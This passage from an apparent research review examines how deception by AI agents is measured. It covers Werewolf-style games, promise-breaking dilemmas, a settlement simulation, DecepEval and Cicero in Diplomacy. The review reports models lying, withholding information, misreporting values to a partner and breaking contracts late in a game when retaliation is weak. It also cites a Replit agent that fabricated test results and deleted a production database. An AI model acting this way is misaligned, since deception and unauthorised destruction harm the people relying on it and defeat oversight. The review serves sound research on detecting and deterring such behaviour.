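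These results are weaker than they look because speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, so a listener who flagged every statement would have been right 69% of the time. The labels are also doubtful. Villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive (107 of 150), almost the same share as the Werewolves' 76% (56 of 74). The abstract gives the Werewolves' rate as 31%, which doesn't match these counts. Many honest players apparently counted hedging and withholding information as deception. A Seer who hides her role to stay alive does mislead the Werewolves, but a benchmark that treats this like Ben's lie will not measure how well the village identifies the Werewolves.

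The assigned roles are a firmer standard because they don't depend on anyone's self-assessment. Suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, so listeners learned something from longer play. Averaged over all statements, though, they suspected the Doctor (61%) and the Seer (55%) more than the Werewolves (53%). Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the Doctor and Seer draw suspicion because they withhold information.

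Bauer asked models playing as liberals to name every other player's role after each round. The best model, R1 Distill 70B, was right 44% of the time. Only two of the five models beat the 37.5% expected from dealing out the roles at random. The comparison is a little harsh, because models could also answer "unknown", which Bauer counted as wrong.

Votes are a poor substitute for asking players privately what they believe. In *Game Arena*, measures based on votes barely differed between models, because players tended to agree on a target before voting. A player may also vote against its own judgment to avoid standing out. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) instead measures what observers believe about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation, which comes closer to measuring deception than votes do.

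### What a win rate hides

Werewolves can win without deceiving anybody. If the Seer and Doctor do nothing and the village exiles a random player each day, the Werewolves win 77% of games and the village wins 23%. The village has a 2/7 chance of catching a Werewolf on the first day. If it does, it has a 7/15 chance of catching the other in time. If it misses, it has a 2/15 chance of catching both. In *WOLF*, the Werewolves won 70 games, the Villagers won 10 and 20 ended without a winner, which is roughly what random exiles would produce.

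Small rule changes can also shift the win rate substantially. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play both sides, filling all eight seats, in 500 games under each of several sets of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of games. The Seer could announce herself at once and the Doctor could protect her every night, which left the Werewolves with few ways to respond. After the researchers banned repeated protection, stopped exiles on tied votes and made a few other changes, the village won 56.7% of games.

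Weak opponents can make a deceiver look skilful. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) ran ten games per model, each with three traitors hidden among seven faithful players. GPT-4o's traitors survived 93% of the time, against 33% for DeepSeek-V3's and GPT-4o-mini's. But each game used one model for every player, so GPT-4o's traitors faced GPT-4o's faithful players, whose votes picked out a traitor only 10% of the time. Random votes on the first day would have done so 37.5% of the time. The traitors may have steered the votes skilfully, or the faithful players may have followed each other into mistakes. Testing GPT-4o's traitors against DeepSeek-V3's faithful players would help to separate these explanations.

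Bauer's opponents were four scripted agents that kept a reputation score for each player and cooperated more with players who had high scores. The human figures below come from games between people, so they aren't directly comparable with Bauer's.

| Player | Won as liberal | Won as fascist | Won as Hitler | Governments approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
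| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% | 66.4% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% | 63.5% |
| Humans | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

R1 Distill 70B's 97% win rate as Hitler may overstate its skill at deception. Bauer attributes it to an accidental match between the model and the role, because Hitler does best by acting like the most agreeable liberal at the table and language models are already agreeable. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 3 27B approved governments about as often as people did and still won 86% of its games as Hitler. Trusting opponents probably explain much of the rest. A model's partner also affects its results. The fascist and Hitler win or lose together, yet every model did much worse as the fascist, when a scripted agent played Hitler.

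Some of these wins may not involve deceptive intent. Gemma 3 12B approved 95% of governments across all its roles, so its votes as Hitler can't have differed much from its votes as a liberal. Those votes as Hitler meet the functional definition of deception if the other players take them as a sign that it is a liberal. The causal definition requires that the model voted that way in order to influence the others, and a model that approves almost everything probably didn't.

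Luck matters most in small studies. A team with an even chance of winning each game will win at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues collected 31,472 games between eight models. The full set contained no loops in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average.

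Their leaderboard also adjusts for roles. They calculate v(m, r), the share of games that model m wins in role r, and imagine a contest in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the role. If the players choose models a and b, the first scores v(a, r) − v(b, r) and the second scores the negative. The third player scores the size of the difference, and so favours roles that separate the models. A model's rating is its average margin over a balanced mix of match-ups from an equilibrium of this contest. Gemini 3 Pro came first and GPT-5 mini last.

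The rating still combines skill at lying with skill at catching liars, but the breakdown by role is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lost ground as the Seer, who has to tell the truth and get others to believe it. Ratings of this kind also compare models only with each other. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier Werewolf leaderboard. It instead compares how accurately a model identifies the mafia in transcripts of human games with how accurately it does so in transcripts of games between models.

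The length of a game can reverse a ranking of models. *So Long Sucker* (2024) analyzes a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues developed in 1950. The game has no secret roles, but only the last player left wins, so every alliance must eventually break. In an informal set of games between language models in January 2026, GPT-OSS won 67% of the short games and Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. In the long games, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS won 10%.

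### When players choose their side

Most hidden-role games assign the deceivers at random, so they can't show whether a model would have chosen to deceive. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets the players decide. At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors, and the defectors learn what everyone chose. Each player then plays a card that helps or harms the mission, and everyone sees the shuffled cards without knowing who played which. After discussion, the cooperators can accuse one player by majority vote. A lone defector earns a bonus if at least three of the five cards harm the mission and the defector escapes accusation. Three harmful cards don't prove that anyone defected, because bad luck would force five well-meaning players to play that many in about 9% of missions.

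The study covered 12 models and more than 1,000 games, with the same rules presented in ten themes, such as a fantasy quest, hospital triage and insurance claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. The theme made a large difference to some models. Qwen2.5 cooperated 95% of the time in the insurance claims theme but only 12% in the fantasy quest. Claude defected mainly in the fantasy theme and in a criminal theme that reverses the moral roles by putting undercover police on the defectors' side.

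These choices measure willingness to deceive better than an assigned role does, but they don't show what a model would do in ordinary work. Olson and colleagues set the payoffs so that defectors would earn more on average, to make up for the risk. A model that plays for points therefore has a reason to defect. The strong effect of the fantasy theme on Qwen2.5 suggests that some models treat deception as acceptable when the task looks like a game.

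Olson and colleagues measured skill at deceiving by how often defectors outscored cooperators. Claude did best, winning nearly half the time, but it defected in only about one mission in twenty. Its result therefore rests on relatively few cases, mostly in the themes where it was willing to defect. Outright falsehoods were again rare, making up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptive speech. Most models relied on influencing the discussion, and some on shifting blame.

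The scoring of accusations accounts for how hard the defectors are to find. With one defector among the other four players, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one loses 1.25 and declining to accuse earns 0.5. Random accusations would average about 0.06 points, which is worse than declining. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser.

Across the 12 models, those that were better at accusing also tended to be better at deceiving. Skill at deceiving did not imply willingness to deceive, since the most skilful deceiver was also the most reluctant. Olson and colleagues then tested versions of the open-weight models modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The Gemma and DeepSeek versions defected much more often, but the modified models were worse at achieving their goals.

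### Arguments for and against ranking deceivers

Researchers using hidden-role games know which players had a reason to deceive, which is one of the hardest things to establish when studying deception. They assign the roles or record the players' choices, so they don't have to infer motives from the transcript. The games also test the ability to deceive under favourable conditions, since a model told to deceive is less likely to refuse. A developer would want to know whether a model can manipulate a group before somebody uses it to do so.

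The logs are also useful for building detectors, because many record a player's private reasoning next to its public messages. The research organisation FAR.AI, for example, has used an Among Us sandbox to test probes. However, the labels apply to players rather than individual statements, so they don't separate a Werewolf's lies from the many true things it says, and a Villager's statements can be wrong. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that the village roles test how well a model resists liars, in a setting where mistakes hurt no one.

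The main objection is that players in these games are told to deceive, or deception is at least the obvious way to win, so a high score shows that a model can deceive but not that it tends to. A low score is also hard to interpret. Bauer attributes the models' weak play as fascists partly to training that rewards honesty and cooperation, so the same models might deceive better after different training. Detectors trained on these games may also learn to recognise role-play instead of deception.

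A public leaderboard for such a game can also act as a slow training reward for gaining trust under false pretences. Developers could also train agents on the game directly, and some researchers have already given agents a bonus for misleading others. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that deception benchmarks could help people build better deceivers, so they deliberately provide no training framework for *LieCraft*.

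Ranking the village instead of the Werewolves doesn't fully remove the danger. Dafoe and colleagues worry that skill at reading others also helps with manipulating them, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, shares this worry. A player that can work out what Cleo knows and whom Dan trusts can use this to protect them or to turn them against each other. The link between accusing and deceiving in *LieCraft* is consistent with this concern, but it may only mean that more capable models are better at both. To find out, researchers would have to train a model only to detect deception and then test whether it had also become a better deceiver.

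Ranking detection separately would remove the direct reward for lying. A benchmark could put the same model in the Werewolf seats every time, then rank the other players by their private guesses about who the Werewolves are. It would have to penalise false accusations, as *LieCraft* does, or a player that suspects everyone could score well. The Werewolves would become too easy to identify as the other players improved, so the designers would need to replace them with better liars from time to time.

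Using the games only for evaluation is a sensible precaution, but it depends on everyone doing so. The code for *LieCraft* is public. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released complete records of their games, including models' reasoning where available, so anyone could train a model on the games the Werewolves won.

Neither precaution changes the incentives inside the game. Villagers can catch a Werewolf, but they can't give it a good reason to tell the truth, because admitting its role helps the other side win. Hidden-role games can therefore reward agents for detecting lies, but not for making honesty worthwhile to an agent that would otherwise lie.

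## Games and simulations in which agents may lie but are not told to

To measure agents' propensity to deceive rather than their capability, researchers give them payoffs or ordinary goals and a way to send messages, without telling them to deceive anyone. The results still depend on the prompt. An instruction to maximise a payoff gives an agent a reason to lie whenever lying would increase that payoff, even if the prompt never mentions lying.

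### Broken promises

Suppose three players start with 5 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. All three promise to contribute everything. If they do, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one contributes nothing instead, it ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this game and five others, with three to five players. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In the El Farol Bar game, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than half the players go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses 5 points if nobody volunteers. The other two games involve a lake whose fish stock collapses if the players catch too many, and a project whose reward depends on the lowest effort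 made by any player.

The researchers wrote the promises themselves. Each model read the rules, the promise made in its name and a list of the other players' promises, and then chose an action. It had no live opponents. The prompt instructed it to maximise its payoff and did not mention keeping promises.

The study counts any departure from the promise as a lie and sorts lies by who would gain if everyone else kept their word. A lie is selfish if the agent gains and the group loses, as in the token game. It is win-win if the agent gains and the group is no worse off, as when a player backs out of volunteering because someone else has promised to do it. An altruistic lie helps the group without benefiting the agent, and a sabotaging lie benefits neither. Some sabotage may be a failed gamble, in which a player backs out when nobody else has promised to volunteer, hoping that someone will step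 in.

On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. They told a win-win lie in 72.9% of the cases that allowed one, and a selfish lie in 38.4%. These two figures come largely from different games, so the gap may not reflect restraint when others would suffer. The token game and the Diner's Dilemma offered selfish lies but no win-win ones, while the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol offered the reverse.

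If every possible promise comes up equally often, an agent that ignored its promises would break half of them in the three games with two possible actions and five in six in the three games with six. The average is 66.7% if every game counts equally. GPT-5 mini broke exactly 66.7% of its promises in groups of three, four and five.

*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes this study, also reports how often the models' written reasoning did not mention the promise they were breaking.

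| Model | Promises broken | Broken promises that the reasoning never mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 59.4% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking is unreflective, meaning that the models choose the action with the highest payoff without considering the promise. The figures for GPT-5 mini fit this conclusion well. However, the evidence from the models' written reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and a model could have considered a promise without mentioning it.

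The models hadn't made these promises themselves, so breaking them wasn't strictly lying. The 56.6% measures how little weight they gave to a commitment made in their name, not whether they would make promises they didn't intend to keep.

### When agents write their own promises

In the thesis's next experiment, the agents still had to announce something, but they chose what to promise. Five agents played each of the six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan that included its intended action and announcement. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and acted after that. For example, an agent lied about its intentions if it planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one and then ordered the expensive one.

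The same model could break few or none of its promises in one game and most of them in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in the minimum-effort game but broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%.

The private plans help to separate lies from changes of mind. GPT-5.2 had planned 99.9% of its broken promises before announcing them in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 4.5% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it typically announced that it would volunteer, saw that others had volunteered too, and backed out. But the planning stage may encourage lies, because asking for an action and an announcement separately suggests that they could differ.

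A high rate of broken promises doesn't always mean that anyone suffered. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises in the Diner's Dilemma, yet averaged 2.99 points each. Each cheap dish adds 3 points to the table's total and each expensive dish adds 2, so almost every agent must have ordered cheap. They must therefore have broken their promises by announcing expensive dishes and ordering cheap ones, which helped the other diners. Shi explains that the agents announced cheap dishes and mostly ordered expensive ones, but that can't have produced an average of 2.99.

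This also makes the results for mixed groups harder to interpret. One Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points, against 2.62 for each Claude agent. Shi suggests that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments and ordered the cheap dish in response. But Llama also ordered the cheap dish among Llama agents that had announced expensive ones, so it may favour the cheap dish whatever the others announce. Announcements probably had some effect, because a Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points when it announced first and 0.23 when it announced last.

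Groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents behaved more as cheap-talk theory would suggest. In the opening round, about nine in ten announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their orders and their payoff of 2 points a round stayed the same. The lies had gained them nothing, because both models ordered the expensive dish whatever the others announced.

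### When agents can stay silent

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a paper by Shi, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, drops the requirement that agents announce anything. The thesis describes the same experiment in more detail. Four agents, all running GPT-5.4, gather food, water and gold in four regions around a shared settlement. The settlement starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water and uses one of each per round, so it runs out of water within ten rounds unless the agents bring more. Each agent sees only the region it is in. Every round, it writes a private plan, can send one public and one private message, and then moves, gathers, delivers supplies or stays put.

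In the aligned groups, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive. In the competitive groups, each agent's goal was to finish with the most resources. The mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one whose goal was to visit all four regions. The researchers ran 50 games with each kind of group, which gave 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

The aligned agents sent the largest share of deceptive messages, which is surprising because they had the least reason to deceive each other.

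| Measure | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages classed as deceptive | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception, including silence | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with either | 24.85% | 22.35% | 30.80% |

This is largely because of how the study counts deception. It compares each message with a log of what the sender has seen. A message counts as deceptive if it claims something missing from the log, says there is nothing notable when the sender saw something notable, or gives a vague account of a large find. Omission therefore counts only if the agent sends a message, so an agent that finds gold and keeps quiet adds nothing to the first row of the table.

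A separate measure, based on the private plans, does count silence. A language model judge records planned deception if an agent writes that it will withhold information and then does so. In competitive groups, 92.9% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message. The competitive groups rank first when planned and unplanned deception are added together, as in the last row.

However, that total may exaggerate deception in the competitive groups. An agent that says nothing about its gold deceives the others only if they take its silence to mean that it found none. All 50 deception benchmarks in Shi's survey tested for false statements, but only nine tested for deception by omission.

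The message rate also overstates deception among the aligned agents. If one agent truthfully reports food in the forest and a second agent, which has never been there, passes the report on, the study counts the second message as a fabrication. Agents trying to save the settlement have good reason to relay such news. Shi acknowledges that checking claims against the actual state of the world would lower the fabrication rates.

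Even the false claims may have been errors, since the aligned agents rarely mentioned an intention to mislead in their plans. Shi describes most of these agents' false reports as confabulation, meaning the model filled gaps in its knowledge with plausible details.

Fabrication rose from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 31–41% in the last. Shi links the increase to dwindling supplies and other pressures, but does not claim to have isolated the cause. Limited memory may also have contributed. The agents received summaries of only the previous two rounds, and later in the game they had more old observations to misremember and more second-hand news to pass on.

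The gap between private and public messages does suggest more deliberate lying. In the competitive groups, 43.7% of private messages were deceptive, compared with 16.3% of public ones. The private figure is uncertain because it comes from only 87 messages, but private messages were also more often deceptive in the other two kinds of group. The experiment used only one model, with little time to reason, and other models may behave differently.

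### A partner who can't see the map

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made one agent another's only source of information. Two drones, Agent 1 and Agent 2, explore a grid of squares worth between −1 and 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sends Agent 1 four target squares with their true values, and Agent 1 passes the list to Agent 2. Agent 2 then chooses a square, and Agent 1 chooses from those left. Each agent's goal is to maximise the team's score first and its own second.

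In one round, the four squares were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. If Agent 1 had reported these values truthfully, Agent 2 could have taken the best square and left Agent 1 with 1 point. Instead, Agent 1 reported the best square as worth 0 and the second best as worth 2. Agent 2 took the second best, and Agent 1 took the best. The team would have scored 3 points either way, so the lie moved one point from Agent 2 to Agent 1 without breaking the rule to put the team first.

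Agent 1 misreported 72 of the 128 values (56.25%) over eight runs of four rounds each, with rates in individual runs from 37.5% to 75%. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which would steer Agent 2 toward the second-best square. Random copying errors would be unlikely to follow this pattern so closely.

Not every false report helped Agent 1. In another round, it reported a square worth −1 as worth 1. Agent 2 was already drawn to a square whose value Agent 1 had inflated to 2, so this false report gained nothing and could have hurt the team. The 56.25% figure counts all false reports, so the rate of profitable lies is lower.

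The experiment also lacks a version in which Agent 1 gains nothing by lying. The researchers could have created one by letting Agent 1 choose first, since it could then take the best square without misleading anyone. If it had still made false reports, something other than the extra point would have to explain them. Checking beforehand that Agent 1 understood the values would help to rule out confusion.

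### Two versions of the same task

*DecepEval* makes this comparison systematically by giving the neutral and induced versions of each task the same facts, files and tools. In one task, an agent handles an aircraft's release to service and learns partway through that the authorisation has been withdrawn because of a safety finding. In the neutral version, the agent is told to follow the ordinary process. In the induced version, it is offered faster processing for the next case if it quickly submits a directive based on the old authorisation. Apart from chance, any difference in how often the agent deceives must come from the passage added to the induced version.

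The table gives the average deception rate over the nine models.

| Type of task | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% |

The increase in deception from neutral to induced cases varied so much between models that it changed their ranking. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of neutral cases and 99.6% of induced ones, while Claude Opus 5 went from 58.3% to 83.3%. A benchmark with only neutral tasks would have ranked Grok 4.5 as much more honest than Claude Opus 5.

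But the added passages don't always isolate an incentive. The one in the aircraft example also tells the agent to preserve the existing basis for the release. In a cybersecurity task, the agent cannot confirm that it has disabled a leaked password-like credential, and the induced version tells it to mark the job as completed. An agent that complies may be following orders more than pursuing a reward. One of the coding tasks isolates the incentive better, because it warns that admitting the code is unchanged may bring a penalty but doesn't tell the agent to claim success.

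Adding more reasons to deceive can also reduce deception. In an experiment with Claude Opus 5 on tool tasks, an incentive alone produced deception in 58.7% of cases. When the researchers added pressure, conflicting goals, and a chance to avoid detection, deception fell to 19.3% and refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model's safety warnings suggest that the combination made the invitation to deceive more obvious. A test that combines several inducements could therefore make a model look safer than a test that offers only a modest reward.

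*DecepEval* covers 28 professional settings, but its example tasks include no second agent that can respond. The reports have named recipients, such as a safety review desk or the owner of a maintenance record, who never reply or act on them. The judge can classify a report as deceptive without the recipient making any decision. The benchmark therefore measures misleading reports, which could matter just as much if the reader were another agent, but not how deception changes when the other side can ask questions, retaliate or stop listening.

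### Payoffs as a cause

To show that payoffs cause lying, researchers have to change the payoff for lying and keep everything else the same. The six promise games don't do this, because they differ in their stories and available actions as well as their payoffs. The settlement simulation comes closer, since the researchers changed the agents' goals and kept the world the same. Compared with aligned goals, competitive goals made GPT-5.4 send fewer messages and plan more often to withhold information, but did not make it tell more lies per message.

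Changing one number in the token game would provide a stronger test. With three players and a pool that grows by half, each token a player contributes returns only half a token to that player, so the player gains by breaking a promise to contribute. If the pool grew fourfold, each token would return 4/3 of a token, and the player would gain by keeping the promise. A model that broke its promises for the payoff should then stop, whereas a model that ignored its promises would still break any promise to contribute less than everything.

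A lie can also change later payoffs, as when agents in the board game Diplomacy punish a player for breaking an agreement. The one-shot promise games do not include this effect, and recipients in *DecepEval* cannot punish anyone.

All these results come from simulations, so they don't establish how often agents deceive each other in live markets or deployments. *DecepEval* cites one incident from actual use as evidence that the concern is more than hypothetical. In 2025, a user of the coding platform Replit reported that its agent had invented data and test results to hide failures, and had deleted a production database without permission. The incident is close to the benchmark's tasks about concealing failures, but it is one user's account, and the agent misled a person rather than another agent.

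Testing the simulations against a live market would require records of what each agent knew, what it told the others and what it earned. Researchers would also need to compare similar deals in which lying would and wouldn't have increased an agent's earnings. The deception rates in these experiments can't replace such records because they depend heavily on the setup. Changing the game raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 0% to 61.9%, and adding a passage raised Grok 4.5's from 3.1% to 99.6%.

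## Experiments in which agents punish or report dishonest peers

In the board game Diplomacy, players can retaliate against anyone who misleads them, because the same players meet every turn and each has an army.

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe on the eve of the First World War. A player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give the example of two rival units that try to enter Paris, one from Burgundy and one from Gascony. Neither gets in unless a third unit, in Picardy, supports one of them. Players therefore need each other's help, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises to give it.

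### Binding contracts

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that could play Diplomacy but not communicate. Each agent used neural networks, trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning, to suggest moves and estimate every player's chance of winning. The researchers then let the agents negotiate by agreeing on contracts instead of exchanging sentences. Each contract restricts what two players may do on the next turn.

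The researchers tried two protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract is peace, which takes effect if both sides propose it. Neither side may then enter a province that the other occupies or a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else do so. Under Propose-Choose, each agent can offer every other agent one contract that fixes all of both agents' moves for the next turn. Each agent then chooses one contract it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one.

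An agent decides whether to propose peace by simulating the next turn with and without it. For contracts that fix exact moves, the agents look for the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. If two players each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal, a contract that raises their chances to 20% and 11% scores 10 × 1 = 10, while one that raises both to 14% scores 4 × 4 = 16. The agents prefer the second contract, although the first adds more in total.

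Kramár and colleagues first tested agents that had to keep their contracts. They ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and silent agents, from one negotiator and six silent agents to six negotiators and one silent agent. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under the Mutual Proposal protocol. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators because each had more partners to choose from.

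### Broken contracts and two ways to respond

The researchers then let agents break contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts as an honest agent would, then moves as if it had not. A Conditional Deviator works out its best move assuming its partner will keep the contract, and breaks the contract whenever it expects to gain. Deviators won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

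These broken promises aren't clearly lies, because neither deviator plans to break a contract when agreeing to it. Both negotiate exactly as honest agents do and choose their moves only afterwards. Their behavior still meets the functional definition of deception, since the partner acts on a false expectation that benefits the deviator.

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent that respond to a broken contract. A Binary Negotiator makes no more contracts with the agent that broke its word. A Sanctioning Agent tries to make that agent lose. Until a partner breaks a contract with it, it picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning, Vᵢ. For the rest of the game, it picks the move that maximises

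Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vⱼ is the deviator's chance of winning and α is the weight on punishment. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 15%, while another would leave them with 18% and 8%. The first scores 5 and the second 10, so the agent gives up 2 percentage points of its own chances to take 7 from the deviator.

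Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defence. When they held at least four of the seven seats, and so outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Sanctioning Agents lose more by punishing when many others break their contracts, because each must then fight several opponents at once.

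The contracts in this experiment are exact and everyone sees the moves, so victims always know when a partner has broken a contract and never punish an honest agent by mistake. Agents that make promises in ordinary language would have to judge whether a vague offer of help was a promise, and a mistaken judgement could start a feud between two honest agents. The agents in this experiment also can't punish false statements about the world, because their contracts contain none.

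### A deviator that waits for the right moment

Simple and Conditional Deviators provoke retaliation early, so Kramár and colleagues also built a Learned Deviator. It keeps every contract until it would gain a lot by breaking one and the other players have little power to retaliate. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers set the thresholds for "a lot" and "little" by trying many combinations against six Sanctioning Agents and keeping the one that won most often.

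| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Win rate compared with a Sanctioning Agent's | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |

The threat of punishment therefore made a self-interested agent keep nearly all its contracts. The agent broke the few others late in the game, when its victims had little time or strength left to retaliate. This fits the repeated-play argument that threats weaken as the end approaches. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also tend to wait until late in the game to betray others.

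The Learned Deviator's advantage is tiny. If every game has one winner, a win rate 1.7% higher than a Sanctioning Agent's means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The true advantage may be even smaller, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations of thresholds, and with roughly 40,000 games per combination, the comparison has a standard error of about 1.4%. The 53% win rate after a break doesn't show that breaking contracts wins games either, because the agent waits until its opponents are weak.

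A benchmark that measured the share of contracts kept would give this agent an almost perfect score. It would give the same score to an agent that made 500 contracts and broke only the one that decided the game, because that agent also kept 99.8% of them. The benchmark would need to give more weight to contracts that the agent could have gained a lot by breaking.

Kramár and colleagues also asked whether a population of Sanctioning Agents would stay honest if its members could keep learning, and found that such a population is only close to an equilibrium. A Sanctioning Agent can gain by occasionally breaking a contract, or by not punishing when doing so would lower its own chances. When everyone is honest, Sanctioning Agents also behave exactly like agents that never punish, so nothing rewards them for staying willing to punish. The researchers suggest having the same agents play many games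 together, or keeping a public record of who broke their word.

### Cicero and its critics

Meta's Diplomacy agent, Cicero, negotiates with people in ordinary English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain that a planning module chooses moves for Cicero and its partner, and a language model then writes a message to fit them. Messages about the current turn are therefore based on what Cicero plans to do when it writes them. In 40 online games, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues called it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

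Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this after reading the game transcripts. Their survey, *AI Deception*, shares its title with the later one by Chen and colleagues. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

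Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official in a Reddit question-and-answer session, wrote that Cicero sometimes changes its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them. When Agence France-Presse asked about the criticism in 2024, Meta did not contest that Cicero had deceived people. It called Cicero "purely a research project", according to the Taipei Times (2024).

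Cicero's design makes broken promises likely even without a plan to deceive. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, then plays the latest version even if it promised something different earlier. Its messages about later turns are based on moves from a model that imitates human players, not on Cicero's own plans. Meta's team added a filter to remove messages that contradicted the plan, but it caught only 65% of them in a test.

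Past conversations also have little influence on Cicero's final choice of move. Cicero adds to each move's expected score 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a human would make that move after the same conversation. On a scale where 1 is outright victory, a move a hundred times less likely than another is penalized by only about 0.014 more, so Cicero will break an agreement for a small gain.

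Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the promise to England, because Cicero had already agreed on the attack with Germany. This is strong evidence against Meta's account, though the imitation model could have produced the promise if it concerned a later turn. Cicero's recorded plan when it sent the message would help settle this. Either way, the promise meets the functional definition of deception, since England believed it and Cicero benefited. The girlfriend story, which has nothing to do with plans, is the kind of excuse made by human players, whose messages Cicero's language model learned from.

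A few transcripts can't show how often Cicero broke its word, so *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used software to extract promised moves from the messages in 24 new games and compared them with the moves that players made. In each game, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some opponents were AI. Cicero won 20 of the games.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise |
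|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% |

Cicero apparently broke its promises less often than people did, so both sides of the dispute are partly right. People nevertheless thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. The separate rates of broken promises for Cicero and for people are rough, because only about half the messages the software flagged contained a broken promise, and it missed 29% of the messages that contained one. It also couldn't detect the betrayal of an alliance if the messages never mentioned a specific move.

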